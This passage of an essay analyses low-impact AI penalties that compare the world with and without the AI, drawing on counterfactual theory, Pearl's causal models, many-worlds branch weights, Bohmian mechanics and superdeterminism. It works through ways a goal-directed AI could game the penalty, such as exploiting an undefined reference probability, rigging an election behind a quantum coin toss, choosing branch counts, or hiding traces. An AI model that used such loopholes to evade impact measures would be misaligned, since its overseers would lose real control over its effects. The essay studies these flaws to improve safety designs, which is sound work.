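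The two views usually give the same penalty. Particles in Dorr's reference world have slightly different positions all the way back, but coarse-graining ignores these differences, and air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices in Shanghai are the same up to activation. The views differ on which calculation produces the reference world. An AI that is certain of the laws assigns probability zero to a world with a miracle in it, so conditioning can lead to Dorr's world but never to Lewis's. However, Dorr's world needs a lawful cause for the blocked signal, and if that cause is usually a power surge, the blackout problem returns.

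There may also be a way to avoid the choice. *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (Gallow, 2022) outlines a theory on which it is true both that nothing would have violated the laws and that the universe's initial conditions would have been the same. Gallow points out that rejecting either claim causes trouble for theories that rely on counterfactuals, such as causal decision theory.

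### Inferring, intervening and predicting

Pearl's causal models replace Lewis's miracle with a calculation. The values of some variables, the background, come from outside the model, and the model's rules determine the rest. To find out what would have happened, one uses the evidence to infer the background, intervenes on the variable in question, and then runs the altered model forward. (Pearl's names for the steps are abduction, action and prediction.)

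Von Kügelgen and colleagues give a small example with three background numbers, a, b and c. The rules are

- A = a
- B = A + b
- C = A + B + c

If someone observes A = 1, B = 2 and C = 2, the background must be a = 1, b = 1 and c = −1. To find what C would have been if B had been 3, we replace the second rule with B = 3 and keep the background the same. A is still 1, so C would have been 1 + 3 − 1 = 3.

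The alternative, called backtracking, keeps all the rules and changes the background. The answer then depends on which background values change. If b rises to 2, C is 3 as before. If a rises to 2, A is 2 and C is 4. If the change is split evenly, so that a and b are both 1.5, C is 3.5. Infinitely many other changes are possible, so a definition has to specify which count as smallest. Von Kügelgen and colleagues think the two methods suit different jobs and that backtracking is useful for diagnosis. A penalty on what the AI causes needs the first method.

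We can apply the same procedure to a simplified trigger, in which the signal fails if there is a power surge or if the gas molecules happen to be in a blocking arrangement. Because the AI is running, we know that neither was the case. We then set the signal to "blocked" directly and run the model forward. The AI stays off, and the lights stay on because there was still no surge. Backtracking could reach the same result by rearranging the molecules, but it could also add a surge, which would cause a blackout in the reference world.

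This is slightly better than intervening without the first step, which left the probability of a surge at its ordinary 0.01. No surge happened on the real day, and inferring the background from the evidence carries that fact into the reference world. The AI also never divides by the probability of ¬X, so the method works even if the AI is certain that the signal got through.

### When the AI is certain of X

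Conditioning on ¬X requires dividing by P(¬X), so the reference world is undefined if the AI is certain of X, since then P(¬X) = 0. The AI could become certain by noticing that it is running, or by learning enough about the gas to calculate the outcome.

An undefined quantity is dangerous in practice because it can take any value. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) discusses this problem for a different design, a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. To stop its predictions from influencing the events they concern, its users could ask about a hypothetical world in which the AI does not exist or has no effect on anything. The hypothetical world can differ from the real one, but it must be consistent. If the hypothesis flatly contradicts the training data, any answer satisfies the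 training objective equally well. Bengio and colleagues worry that a hidden goal-directed process inside the system could exploit this freedom by choosing the answers that serve it.

A low-impact AI has goals by design, so it has a stronger incentive to exploit an undefined reference probability. The plan that rigs the election makes Alice certain to win. With a reference probability of 0.5 and μ = 10, the penalty was 5. If the reference probability is undefined and the AI is free to set it to 1, then R = 0 and the AI keeps its full reward.

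Bengio and colleagues recommend keeping questions consistent, and suggest that a second copy of the Scientist AI could judge whether releasing an answer would do harm. The second copy does not change the first one's prediction. That may be enough for a system that only answers questions, but it would not fix the penalty, because the arbitrary number is already part of the score the low-impact AI maximizes.

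A signal that is almost certain to get through can be worse than one that is certain to. Suppose the gas blocks one signal in a million, and after a blocked signal there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that somebody starts the machine by hand. Before the AI takes into account that it is running, the reference world is nearly what the designers wanted, with the AI off in 99.9% of cases. Afterwards, the only blocked-signal cases left are those where somebody started it by hand. P(¬X) is about one in a billion, so the division works and nothing looks wrong, but the reference world now contains a running AI with the same plans. R is therefore close to zero for every plan, including the worst.

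*Reduced impact AI* has a related case. Armstrong wants to let the AI affect the world through one output wire, and supposes that if the signal fails, random fluctuations in a gas type the output instead. But if a coherent message appeared despite ¬X, people would think that something other than the signal, perhaps a cosmic ray, had turned the AI on. So Armstrong specifies that in the reference world the gas produced the message. He credits Daniel Dewey with pointing out the problem.

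The usual remedy is to calculate from a prior that predates the observation, as Armstrong and Levinstein do. This works if the AI has only noticed that it is running, because the prior still gives ¬X a probability of one in a million. It fails if the prior already includes enough detail about the gas to settle the outcome. It also fails for a pseudorandom trigger whose seed the AI knew all along, because ¬X then contradicts arithmetic and there is no unknown starting condition to vary.

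An older prior fixes this but creates a new loophole. Suppose that after activation the AI learns that the election is tied, and that the last voter will choose Alice if he has apricots for breakfast and Bob if he has biscuits. The AI serves him apricots so that Alice wins. Under the old prior, one man's breakfast changes Alice's chances by perhaps 0.0001, so the penalty is 10 × 0.0001, or 0.001. Given what the AI now knows, it has raised her chances from 0.5 to 1, so the penalty should be 5. An AI whose penalty is based on an old prior can therefore cause large effects with almost no penalty if it learned how to cause them after the prior was fixed.

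The designers need a distribution that leaves out the trigger's outcome and its consequences but keeps all other information. Pearl's three steps come close to providing one, since they infer the background from all the evidence and then change only the signal. The drawback is that the comparison now uses everything the AI knows.

### Hurricanes and perfect predictors

Suppose the list contains one variable: whether a hurricane strikes Florida next year. An ordinary forecaster would give it a credence of 0.1 whether the AI is on or off, so R = 0. Now suppose a perfect predictor finds that the hurricane occurs only if the AI runs, because the warm air from its cooling fans sets off a long chain of events that leads to it. Then P(V|X) = 1 and P(V|¬X) = 0, so R = 1, and with μ = 10 the AI loses 10 points.

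Such results would be common. If the two worlds' weather is effectively unrelated by next year, the chance that exactly one of them has the hurricane is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. With a thousand such independent variables, some would almost certainly differ. A perfect predictor assigns probability 1 to one complete description of each world, so R is 0 if the descriptions agree in every detail and 1 otherwise. In practice, R would be 1 for almost every plan, including doing nothing.

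A penalty that is the same for every plan doesn't change which plan the AI prefers. The modest plan from the election example, with u = 0.9, would score 0.9 − 10 = −9.1, and the plan that rigs the election would score 1 − 10 = −9, so the AI would rig the election. Alternatively, it could use its perfect foresight to search for a tiny action whose later effects return every listed variable to its value in the reference world. The AI would then be controlling the world very closely in order to look harmless.

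This problem was behind much of the 2012 discussion of Armstrong's scheme. In the critic's story, somebody asks an AI whether a computation ever halts, the AI answers "yes", and seeing the answer makes the person sneeze. The sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI realizes this, breaks out of its box, and carefully destroys Florida in the way that most closely resembles a hurricane.

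The defender replied that such differences average out under chaos, leaving the hurricane at its background probability. Another participant objected that this probability exists nowhere "except in ignorance of what will actually occur". In the story, the hurricane happens only in the world without the sneeze, and that is a fact about physics. The defender answered that the AI's ignorance was enough, citing Yao's XOR lemma, a result in complexity theory. Roughly, the lemma says that if a bounded reasoner has some difficulty predicting each of many independent yes-or-no facts, it can predict whether an odd number of them are true hardly better than by random guessing.

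The defender's odd-or-even model of the hurricane, with its million small events, shows how much ignorance this takes. If the AI has an independent probability p of being wrong about each of the other events, then changing one event shifts the hurricane's probability by (1 − 2p) raised to roughly the millionth power.

| Chance of error about each event | Shift from changing one event |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 10⁻⁸⁷⁷⁴ |
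| 1 in a million | about 0.14 |
| 1 in a billion | about 0.998 |

The defender's opponent was right that the shift stays above zero if the AI has any information at all about every event, but the defender was right that the shift is extremely small until that information is nearly perfect. They mostly disagreed about which case to discuss. The defender's argument is stronger for any AI that could be built soon, at least for effects that pass through chaotic systems. But the protection comes entirely from the AI's ignorance, so it would be unwise to rely on it for a system that might become vastly better at prediction.

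Armstrong had noticed part of this in the 2012 post. He told readers to estimate the probability of an outcome with X, estimate it with ¬X, and only then take the difference. Estimating the difference directly goes wrong under chaos, because an AI may have no idea where next year's hurricanes will be and still be confident that they will be in different places in the two worlds. In the Florida example, comparing the estimates gives 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, while the expected difference between the actual outcomes is 0.18. The two methods converge as the AI's knowledge improves, because each estimate approaches the actual outcome.

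An AI that works with its latest beliefs can also have an awkward incentive to avoid information. If it could run the perfect forecast for Florida, it would expect doing so to raise R from 0 to 0.18 on average. That is a penalty of 1.8 points, while u is at most 1, so the AI would do better not to run the forecast unless it expected the forecast to help it steer the weather.

### Noise in the future data

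In *Reduced impact AI*, Armstrong cannot rely on the AI's limits, because he brings in a perfect reasoner deliberately. He imagines a slice of the universe fifty years after activation and one metre thick, in the sense that everything has to pass through it to reach the further future. S is the data in that slice, meaning the position and velocity of every particle. An idealized version of the AI's probability module, with almost unlimited time and storage, examines S for evidence that the AI ever ran. The real AI estimates what the ideal one would find, and tries to keep down the expected value of

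P(S|X, B) / P(S|¬X, B)

A ratio close to 1 means that fifty years later, even a far better reasoner could not tell whether the AI had been on.

Under deterministic laws this would fail immediately if S were exact, because the ideal module could run the laws backwards from S to the moment of activation and check the wire. Armstrong therefore makes S slightly noisy, and remarks that in a deterministic universe only this noise prevents the module from reconstructing the past perfectly. He thinks a little noise is enough. That seems right for microscopic details. If running the laws backwards doubles an error every day, an atom-sized error takes about 57 days to grow to the size of the Earth, and the module has to go back fifty years.

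This kind of noise blurs an electron's position but does not hide larger traces, such as a tape recording or a fingerprint, which an impact penalty should catch. One commenter suggested that the AI might run amok for 49 years and spend the last year putting everything back. The reply was that it would have to recreate the art, engineering and people of those years, and also catch the light that had already left the solar system. S could also be less noisy far from Earth, to make the deception even harder. Lewis makes a similar point about Nixon's button, arguing that pressing it takes one small miracle but removing the traces takes a great many different ones.

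However, noise in S is not enough, because a hurricane is easy to see even in blurred data. The hurricane doesn't count as evidence because, given only B, the module assigns it a probability of 0.1 both with and without the AI, so it contributes a factor of 0.1/0.1 = 1 to the ratio. If B included the exact state of the atmosphere and the laboratory at activation, the module could calculate which of the two worlds has the hurricane, and blurring S would not help. The designers therefore have to leave the fine detail out of B as well, while keeping the facts that an AI could use to tip an election on purpose.

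### Whether irreducible chance would prevent the sharpening

Suppose instead that some quantum events really are undetermined. Then nobody has to choose between miracles and an altered past. As *Space-time counterfactuals* observes, most uses of counterfactuals in quantum theory assume that indeterminism makes the supposed event compatible with the actual past. With a quantum trigger, an AI that knew every detail of the world before activation would still give ¬X a positive probability. (It would still have to set aside the observation that it is running.)

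Chance would help with the hurricane too, though perhaps not completely. Undetermined events in the air also grow, and once they are large enough to decide the weather, even a perfect predictor can offer only probabilities. The defender in 2012 made this argument, and added that what he does today hardly affects the odds of tomorrow's coin toss, even if he is omniscient. But the warm air from a cooling fan is a larger disturbance than a single quantum fluctuation. Suppose it is a thousand times as large as all the relevant quantum noise, and both double every day. The fan's effect then reaches the scale of a storm about ten days before the noise does. During those ten days, a perfect predictor could predict a storm with the AI on and none with it off, and R would be 1. Later weather would be uncertain again in both worlds, but a storm in that window could sink a ship or delay an election,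 and those differences would last.

The predictor could also remain ignorant in a deterministic world. Pilot-wave theory is deterministic, but under it no observer can know the full state. The AI's credences about the trigger and the weather would therefore be as spread out as under a collapse theory, and the penalty would be the same.

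## The reference world if every outcome happens in some branch

If many-worlds is right, a quantum trigger produces both of the worlds that the penalty compares, so the reference world is as real as the AI's own. The penalty doesn't change as long as the AI calculates probabilities within each branch. But it fails under some slightly different wordings that an AI or its designers could mistake for equivalent ones.

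### The state after the trigger

Just after a quantum trigger has acted, the state of the universe is

√(1−ε) |on⟩|W_on⟩ + √ε |off⟩|W_off⟩

Physicists write a quantum state as a label between a bar and an angle bracket. Here |on⟩ is the state of a trigger that has let the signal through, and |off⟩ is one that has blocked it. |W_on⟩ and |W_off⟩ are the corresponding states of everything else, including the laboratory, the AI and the Shanghai stock exchange. The plus sign means the universe is in both combinations at once. The numbers in front are amplitudes, and their squares, 1−ε and ε, are the branch weights. For the one-in-a-million trigger, ε is 0.000001. Decoherence is the process by which the two parts of the state practically stop interfering with each other once the result has left traces in the air, the wiring and people's memories.

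Each part goes on dividing, so the off branch soon contains smaller branches in which Alice wins the election and others in which Bob does. Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, states how many-worlds theorists assign probabilities inside a branch. If an observer's branch has weight w₀ and the part of it in which an event happens has weight w, the event's probability for that observer is w/w₀. If Alice wins in half of the off branch by weight, her probability of winning there is 0.5, however small the off branch's total weight is.

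The same thing happens for any variable. The part of the off branch in which V takes some value has weight ε × p, where p is the probability that |W_off⟩ would give that value on its own. Dividing by ε leaves p. On a collapse theory, the state jumps to |off⟩|W_off⟩ with probability ε, and from then on the probability of that value is again p. So P(V|¬X) is the same number on both theories, and so is P(V|X). R is therefore the same for every plan. (Spontaneous-collapse theories predict minute departures from standard quantum mechanics, but nothing like an election result would reveal them.)

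The zero-probability problem from the previous section still arises under many-worlds. An AI that has noticed it is running knows it is not in the off branch, so it still has to calculate from the standpoint of the branch before the trigger acted.

### Trace distance

The coarse-grained penalty compares the two branches using a list of variables. A participant in the discussion of *The mathematics of reduced impact* suggested using the trace distance, a standard measure in quantum theory that needs no such list.

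The first step is to describe the world outside the AI's box by a density matrix, a table of numbers that gives the probability of every result of every possible measurement there. Physicists obtain it by averaging over whatever is inside the box, which they call tracing out the box. If ρ_on and ρ_off are the density matrices for the two branches, then

T = ½ Tr|ρ_on − ρ_off|

Diagonalizing the difference between the two matrices gives a list of positive and negative numbers, and T is half the sum of their absolute values. T is 0 if no measurement could tell the branches apart, even statistically, and 1 if some measurement would always tell them apart.

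T also limits the coarse-grained penalty. Each density matrix has a total of 1, so the positive numbers in the difference add up to T and the negative ones to −T. At most, a measurement result can pick up all of the positive part or all of the negative part, so its probability cannot differ between the branches by more than T. "The variables on the list have these values" is one such result, and therefore

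R = max |P(V|X) − P(V|¬X)| ≤ T

T does not shrink as the list grows, unlike the largest gap in any one cell. If the AI rigs the election, T is at least 0.5 no matter what else is on the list.

The 2012 suggestion was about butterfly effects. One reader had asked whether quantum randomness would drown them out, especially with many worlds, and the reply was that butterfly effects in a classical universe should carry over to many worlds. The proposer thought the effects would disappear if one traced out the box and used trace distance, though he was not very confident. The critic who had told the story about Florida could not see how this would help.

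The mathematics partly supports the proposer. Applying the same physical process to two states can never increase the trace distance between them. So if T is 0.05 when the AI shuts down, the probability of a hurricane in Florida a year later can differ between the two states by at most 0.05, however chaotic the weather is.

But T has to be small to begin with. If waste heat from the box shifts one air molecule's bell-shaped wave packet by a tenth of its width, T is about 0.05. If the heat shifts 10,000 molecules independently by that much, T is 1 to ten decimal places. Random jostling outside the box would blur the packets and lower T, but a cooling fan disturbs far more than 10,000 molecules. Unless the box were extremely well insulated, a penalty equal to T would therefore be close to its maximum for almost any plan, including doing nothing. T is thus more useful as an upper limit on R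 than as a replacement for it.

Another commenter went further and argued that, under many-worlds, the AI's choice between outputting 0 and 1 has no impact at all if a quantum coin toss then determines whether the bit is flipped. Whichever bit the AI chooses, the result is 0 in one branch and 1 in another. T is zero here as long as nobody outside the box can find out how the coin landed. Anyone who could would be able to undo the flip and read the AI's original answer.

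### Three ways to lose the comparison

"The AI was turned on" does not specify a branch. If the AI takes it to mean "turned on in some branch", the statement is true of the whole state above, whatever the value of ε. Then P(X) is 1 and P(¬X) is 0, so the reference world is undefined.

The problem is worse if the designers define the two events separately as "on somewhere" and "off somewhere". Both events are then certain, and conditioning on a certainty changes nothing, so the two distributions are identical and R is zero for every plan, including the one that rigs the election. Nothing in the calculation would look wrong. Adding "in this branch" helps only if the AI interprets the phrase correctly. If the AI takes it to mean the branch in which it is now calculating, X is certain again, because the AI can calculate only where it is on. The definition has to start from the branch that existed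 just before activation and divide that branch's future into a part with the signal and a part without it.

"The world" is ambiguous in a similar way. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* defines P over a set of worlds, and an AI that believes in many-worlds could treat the entire quantum state as one world. *On Time chez Dummett* (2014) describes two proposals by Wallace for interpreting the language of people who live in a branching universe. In the first, a possible world is one branch, and in the second, it is the whole branching structure. The penalty requires the first, because under the second every world contains both branches, so there is no world in which the AI stayed off and no single answer to who won the election. The AI could instead add up the weights of the branches in which Alice wins. If it rigs the election, her total is 0.999999 × 1 + 0.000001 × 0.5, or 0.9999995, but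 there is no second total to subtract from it. To get one, the AI would have to imagine a different starting state for the universe or a violation of Schrödinger's equation, which is the same choice between an altered past and a miracle.

Counting branches instead of weighing them still allows a comparison, but it can produce the wrong penalty. Suppose the off branch divides into two branches of equal weight, one for each candidate. Counting and weighing then both give Alice a probability of 0.5. Now suppose the AI rigs the election so that, within the on branch, Alice wins with weight 0.999 and Bob with weight 0.001. There are still two branches, so counting gives Alice 0.5 and a penalty of zero, while weighing gives a gap of 0.499 and, with μ = 10, a penalty of 4.99. Counting can also give a large penalty to an AI that leaves the election alone. If the AI follows a victory for Alice with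 a quantum measurement that has nine possible results, there are nine branches for Alice and one for Bob, so counting gives Alice 0.9 and a penalty of 4.

How the AI weighs the whole on branch against the whole off branch does not affect the penalty. An AI that treated the two as equal would badly misjudge the probability of X, but conditioning removes that probability from the penalty.

According to *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025), physicists tried branch counting in the 1970s and later critics discredited it. Simon Saunders revived a different version in 2021, in which branches with equal amplitudes receive equal probabilities. If we apply his version to the rigged election by dividing it into 1,000 branches of equal weight, Alice wins in 999 of them, and counting branches gives the same probability as weighing them.

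Wallace objects to ordinary counting on the more basic ground that there is no such thing as the number of branches. Branching is continuous, and the count depends on how finely one chooses to distinguish branches. He says that agents branch at least trillions of times a second, "though really any count is arbitrary". An AI whose penalty depended on a count could therefore draw the boundaries between branches in whatever way made its plan look harmless.

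### Why use the weights

The physicist David Deutsch argued in 1999 that decision theory gives a reason to treat branch weights as probabilities, and described the result as deriving "a 'tends to' from a 'does'". Wallace turned the argument into a formal proof. He claims that anyone who knows quantum mechanics and has rational preferences must follow the Born rule, acting as if branch weights were probabilities.

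The simplest case is a measurement with two results, + and −, of equal amplitude. One bet pays a prize on + and another pays the same prize on −. The agent then erases the record of the result and keeps only the prize, if there is one. The two bets leave the same quantum state, so the agent has no reason to prefer either.

Suppose instead that + has weight 2/3 and − has weight 1/3, and that the bet pays on +. The agent can split the + branch into two equal branches with a further measurement that doesn't affect the prize. There are then three branches of weight 1/3, two of which contain the prize, so the bet is worth as much as one that pays on two of three equally weighted results. The same method works for other fractions, and further assumptions about continuity extend the result to irrational weights.

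The second step depends on an axiom called branching indifference, which says that an agent does not care about being divided into branches if every branch has the same reward. This axiom rules out branch counting. Wallace defends it on practical grounds, arguing that nobody could carry out a strategy that depends on the number of branches, because there is no such number.

Much of the criticism concerns the axioms. *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation* (2008) objects that Wallace proved only that his assumptions imply the Born rule. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2018) concludes that Wallace's axioms are not reasonable enough to be requirements of rationality. *Summing to Uncertainty* (2026) examines technical gaps in Deutsch's original version and judges that one, about continuity, is not a genuine problem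 because a hidden assumption fills it.

Adlam and Barandes (2026), in *Against Many Worlds*, argue that no repair is possible. The natural reason to be rational in Wallace's sense is that you will probably do better, but that reason uses the notion of probability that the proof was supposed to provide. Some branches contain people who break all of Wallace's rules and prosper, whom Adlam and Barandes call Costanza agents after the *Seinfeld* character who succeeds by doing the opposite of what seems sensible. Adlam and Barandes also deny that weights can be probabilities when nothing selects a branch. If 43 of the 100 marbles in a jar are red, 43% is a fraction, and it becomes a probability only when somebody draws a marble at random.

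I think the penalty needs less than Deutsch and Wallace try to prove.

The designers can write branch weights into the definition of R. Adlam and Barandes object that a bare instruction to follow the Born rule gives a sceptic no reason to obey, but the AI doesn't need to be persuaded of a formula that is part of its goal. It could still come to doubt the weights in its general beliefs, which also affect P. If it did so for Adlam and Barandes's reasons, it ought to abandon many-worlds, since they conclude that the interpretation cannot account for quantum mechanics' predictions. If it then adopted a collapse theory, the reference probabilities would be the same as before.

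The designers could not rely on Wallace's theorem in any case, because a low-impact AI can violate one of the theorem's axioms. Diachronic consistency requires that if all of an agent's future selves would prefer one course of action, the agent prefers it now. Suppose that controlling the election would earn the AI its full u of 1, whichever candidate it installed. It plans to toss a quantum coin, then install Alice on heads and Bob on tails. Before the toss, Alice's probability is 0.5, as in the reference world, so R is zero and the plan scores 1. After the toss, if the AI recalculates using the result, installing the chosen candidate gives an R of 0.5 and a score of −4. Both future selves would then prefer to do nothing, but the AI prefers the plan before the toss, which violates the axiom.

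This also creates a loophole, because the AI can take over the election without a penalty if the designers fix its probabilities before the toss. An ordinary coin would also work, but with a quantum coin on many-worlds, both takeovers actually happen.

### A reference world with people in it

On many-worlds, "if the gas had blocked the signal, Alice would have had an even chance" describes real people in a laboratory in another branch. The AI cannot see or affect them, because decoherence has separated the branches. This suits the designers, since the AI can't make the two worlds more similar by tampering with the reference world and can reduce R only through what it does in its own branch.

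The philosopher Alastair Wilson builds a general theory of possibility on this idea in his 2020 book *The Nature of Contingency*. He argues that the possible worlds philosophers use to analyse "could" and "would" are the branches of many-worlds quantum mechanics. The podcast Multiverses illustrates his view with the claim that if the physicist Leo Szilard had not caught Spanish flu, nobody would have invented the atom bomb. On Wilson's account, this is a claim about the branches in which Szilard did not catch the flu.

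A review of *The Nature of Contingency* describes the chance of an event as the weight of the branches that contain it. On this account, "actual" works like "here", so the people in each branch correctly call their own branch actual. An agent's credence in a statement should equal the proportion of worlds matching the agent's own so far in which the statement is true. If we apply this just before activation and keep only the worlds in which the gas then blocks the signal, we get P(V|¬X). We don't have to choose between Lewis's miracle and Dorr's altered past, because both branches obey the same laws and have the same history up to the trigger.

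Wilson thinks that the worlds run in parallel and never share a past. On this view, there were always at least two laboratories, exactly alike until the gas acted, rather than one that divided. Wilson accepts in *Everettian Quantum Mechanics Without Branching Time* that the physics allows either picture, and *Chance in the Everett interpretation* (2016) also treats sameness of the past as favoring neither. The weights, and so the penalty, are the same on both. But parallel worlds make the AI's prior uncertainty easier to explain, because the AI was uncertain which of several matching worlds it had been in all along.

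Several objections concern possibilities that no branch contains. *The End of Time?* argues that branches are parts of the one actual world rather than possible worlds, because the actual quantum state determines what they are. Le Bihan, in another review of the book, calls this the usual interpretation. *Strong Determinism* (2022) points out that if contingency is variation across branches, the initial state they all share could not have been different, even though the standard laws allow many initial states. The review of *The Nature of Contingency* observes that worlds with different laws also seem possible.

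These objections hardly affect the reference world. In *What Everett Couldn't Know*, Schoonen (2024) separates Wilson's claim that every branch is a possible world from the claim that every possible world is a branch. The designers need only the first claim, and only for a branch they have arranged to produce.

Schoonen's own objection, which is more relevant, is that Wilson can't explain why imagining a situation or remembering similar ones is a good guide to what the branches contain. A man deciding whether he can cross a road before a car arrives uses these methods instead of solving Schrödinger's equation. An AI estimating P(V|¬X) would be in much the same position. It could not calculate the wavefunction of the Shanghai stock exchange, so it would have to use ordinary market models and treat their forecasts as estimates of branch weight. Past frequencies give it some reason to trust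 those forecasts, at least if branch weights behave like probabilities.

### Triggers that are not quantum by design

If the designers use an ordinary gas, there is almost certainly still a branch where the signal is blocked. Wallace remarks that chaotic systems are probably the main source of branching, and colliding molecules are a good example. Albrecht and Phillips likewise argue that everyday randomness has a quantum origin.

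The weight of the off branch depends on the moment from which the AI measures it. A molecule of ordinary air collides billions of times a second, so a branch that existed one second before activation has divided into many different arrangements of molecules by the time the signal arrives. The arrangements that block the signal should then have about the weight that ordinary statistics suggest. A picosecond before the signal arrives, most molecules will not collide again in time, so the outcome is almost settled in nearly every branch and the weight of a blocked signal is close to zero.

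Starting too early brings back the problem of the power surge, which accompanied 98% of blocked signals in the earlier example. Suppose instead that the AI measures from one second before activation, when the sky is clear, the grid is stable, and the chance of a surge in that second is one in a billion. With the other figures unchanged, P(surge|¬X) falls to about 0.000005. A starting point shortly before activation, but early enough for many collisions to occur in between, would therefore give the designers nearly the reference world they want.

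A pseudorandom trigger is less promising. A given seed produces the same output in every branch that contains it. If quantum noise influenced the choice of seed, perhaps through the timing of somebody's keystrokes, other branches have other seeds, some of which block the signal. But those branches split from the AI's branch when the person typed, and they also differ in anything else that used the seed. If the trigger depends on a digit of π, that digit is the same in every branch, and the signal fails only where the equipment does.

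Such failures may have some weight, but they can produce a bad reference world. Suppose stray radiation flips the decisive bit with weight 10⁻¹⁵, and a surge stops the signal with weight 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Surges then account for 99.9998% of the off branch's weight. So even if everything possible happens somewhere, the reference world consists mostly of branches where the signal fails in the most likely way.

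It is also unclear whether the faintest branches exist. Adlam and Barandes discuss "super-maverick" branches, in which events go so far against the odds that even the rules of a bet break down. They quote Wallace's suggestion in a later book that structures this faint are not "robustly present", and ask where the threshold lies and what sets it. There is a related dispute about decoherence, which separates branches only if we may ignore small interference terms. If we may ignore them only because they are improbable, the argument for branches already assumes the Born rule. *Incoherent?* (2025) accepts that the argument would be circular if decision theory were the only reason to ignore these terms.

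An AI that ignored low-weight branches too readily could discard its own reference world and leave P(V|¬X) undefined. The threshold for ignoring a branch would have to be very low to be believable, because anyone who tosses 100 fair quantum coins sees a particular series of results with a weight of only about 8 × 10⁻³¹. A deliberate one-in-a-million trigger is far above that weight, but a failure that requires trillions of molecules to move together by chance may be far below it.

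## When the AI revises its account of where the randomness comes from

Even without adopting determinism or many-worlds, an AI can end up with a strange reference world just by being unsure how its own trigger works. Suppose the designers replace the gas with a half-silvered mirror and send one photon at it. If the photon passes through, the AI turns on (X), and if the mirror reflects it, the AI stays off (¬X).

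### Objections to the half-silvered mirror

Hidden variables may determine whether the photon is reflected, and nobody knows what else they affect. If one of them also influenced next year's weather, a reflected photon would be evidence about that weather. No test for randomness could completely rule out such a link.

The definition of X also doesn't specify the mechanism. "The photon passed" can be true under standard quantum optics or in a world where light and mirrors interact in some other way that makes passing more likely. Conditioning on X raises the AI's credence in theories that made X likely, and conditioning on ¬X does the same for theories that made ¬X likely. If those theories predict different futures, the comparison includes the difference between the theories as well as the difference the AI makes.

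The designers could respond by defining X as "the photon passed, and current quantum theory correctly describes how". But current theory may be slightly wrong. Suppose the AI has found the correct theory and invented a machine that would destroy the Earth according to that theory, but would do little according to ours. Both sides of the comparison now assume our theory, so the probability that the Earth is destroyed is zero given X and zero given ¬X. The penalty is therefore zero, and the AI builds the machine.

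How serious the worry about hidden variables is depends on what the hidden variables are like.

### Bohmian mechanics

In Bohmian mechanics, the pilot-wave theory of de Broglie and Bohm, the hidden variables are particle positions. Manero, Muciño and Okon (2025), in *A disputable assumption behind the empirical equivalence*, set out its two laws. The wavefunction follows Schrödinger's equation, and a "guiding equation" fixes each particle's velocity from the wavefunction and the positions of all the particles. In a simple one-dimensional model of a barrier, particles can't overtake one another, so those near the front of the wave packet get through and those near the back bounce off. With a one-in-a-million trigger of this kind, a blocked signal would mean that the particle had started in the rearmost millionth of its packet.

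Whether it would mean anything more depends on an assumption called quantum equilibrium. At some initial time, the probability of each arrangement of the universe's particles equals the squared size of the wavefunction there, and the two laws then preserve this match. From it follows a formula that *Quantum Equilibrium and the Origin of Absolute Uncertainty* treats as the source of all the theory's statistics. Write q for the positions of the particles in the trigger, E for the positions of all other particles, and ψ for the wavefunction that the trigger has, given E. Then

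P(q|E) = |ψ(q)|²

The environment affects the probabilities for q only through ψ. Once the AI knows ψ, it would learn nothing about the positions of the particles that make up the power grid or the Shanghai stock exchange by finding out where in the wave packet the particle started. ¬X is therefore as independent of the rest of the world as it is in ordinary quantum mechanics. If the designers isolate the trigger badly, so that ψ itself depends on the state of the power supply, Bohmian mechanics doesn't remove that dependence.

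This is reassuring only if quantum equilibrium holds. *Bohmian Mechanics as the Foundation of Quantum Mechanics* states that the theory's predictions match the standard ones under this assumption, and suggests that violations on the scale of the universe would be as conspicuous as violations of thermal equilibrium. *Bohmian mechanics is not deterministic* (2022) is more critical. It derives the usual statistics for small systems only under restrictive independence assumptions, and concludes that the theory has moved the source of indeterminism without removing it. The penalty works equally well if the randomness comes from the initial positions. But the trigger's independence then depends on an assumption about how those positions were distributed, so it would no longer be guaranteed for an AI that kept the guiding equation and dropped the assumption.

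Manero and colleagues dispute a different part of the standard account, the claim that nobody inside a Bohmian universe could know more about a particle's position than |ψ|² allows. They argue that this follows only if all information is stored in the positions of things. In their counterexample, two particles share a joint state, with the first near one of two places and the second having one of two opposite momenta. Knowing the second particle's position leaves the odds at 50/50 for where the first one is, but knowing the second particle's velocity would show which place the first is near. If an AI could use velocities in this way, it could predict its own trigger, become certain of X, and face the zero-probability problem.

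### Superdeterminism

Some theories that try to avoid the instantaneous influences of Bohmian mechanics have a more threatening kind of hidden variable. Bell's theorem helps show what these theories give up. *Bell's Theorem, Quantum Probabilities, and Superdeterminism* (Chen 2020) presents a version of the theorem using a calcium atom that emits two photons in opposite directions. Each photon meets a polarizer, which either passes or absorbs it.

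- If the polarizers point the same way, the two photons always do the same thing.
- If the directions differ by 30 degrees, 25% of pairs disagree.
- If they differ by 60 degrees, 75% of pairs disagree.

Without any instantaneous influence, each pair must leave the atom with a shared result already set for every angle. If a pair's results at 0 and 60 degrees differ, its result at 30 degrees must differ from one of them. Only 25% of pairs differ between 0 and 30, and only 25% between 30 and 60, so at most 50% can differ between 0 and 60, but the observed figure is 75%.

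The argument assumes that the pairs measured at one setting are a fair sample of all the pairs. *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science* (2025) calls this measurement independence, meaning that the device settings have no statistical correlation with the hidden variables. Superdeterminism rejects this assumption, and *The burden of Fundamentality* (2026) defines it as the view that the hidden variables determine or constrain the settings. Chen shows how this removes the contradiction. Of the 100 pairs measured with polarizers at 0 and 60 degrees, 75 carry answers that disagree at those angles, compared with only 25 of the 100 pairs at each of the other settings. Each group fits the predictions for its own setting, but none is representative of all the pairs.

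Waegell and McQueen (2025) generalize this in *From statistical dependence to the space of possible superdeterministic theories*, where they call a theory superdeterministic if it entails that random sampling systematically fails to give representative samples. An activation trigger is also a random sampling procedure. It sorts the possible histories of the world into "on" and "off", and the reference world is useful only if the "off" group is representative in every respect except what follows from the AI's absence.

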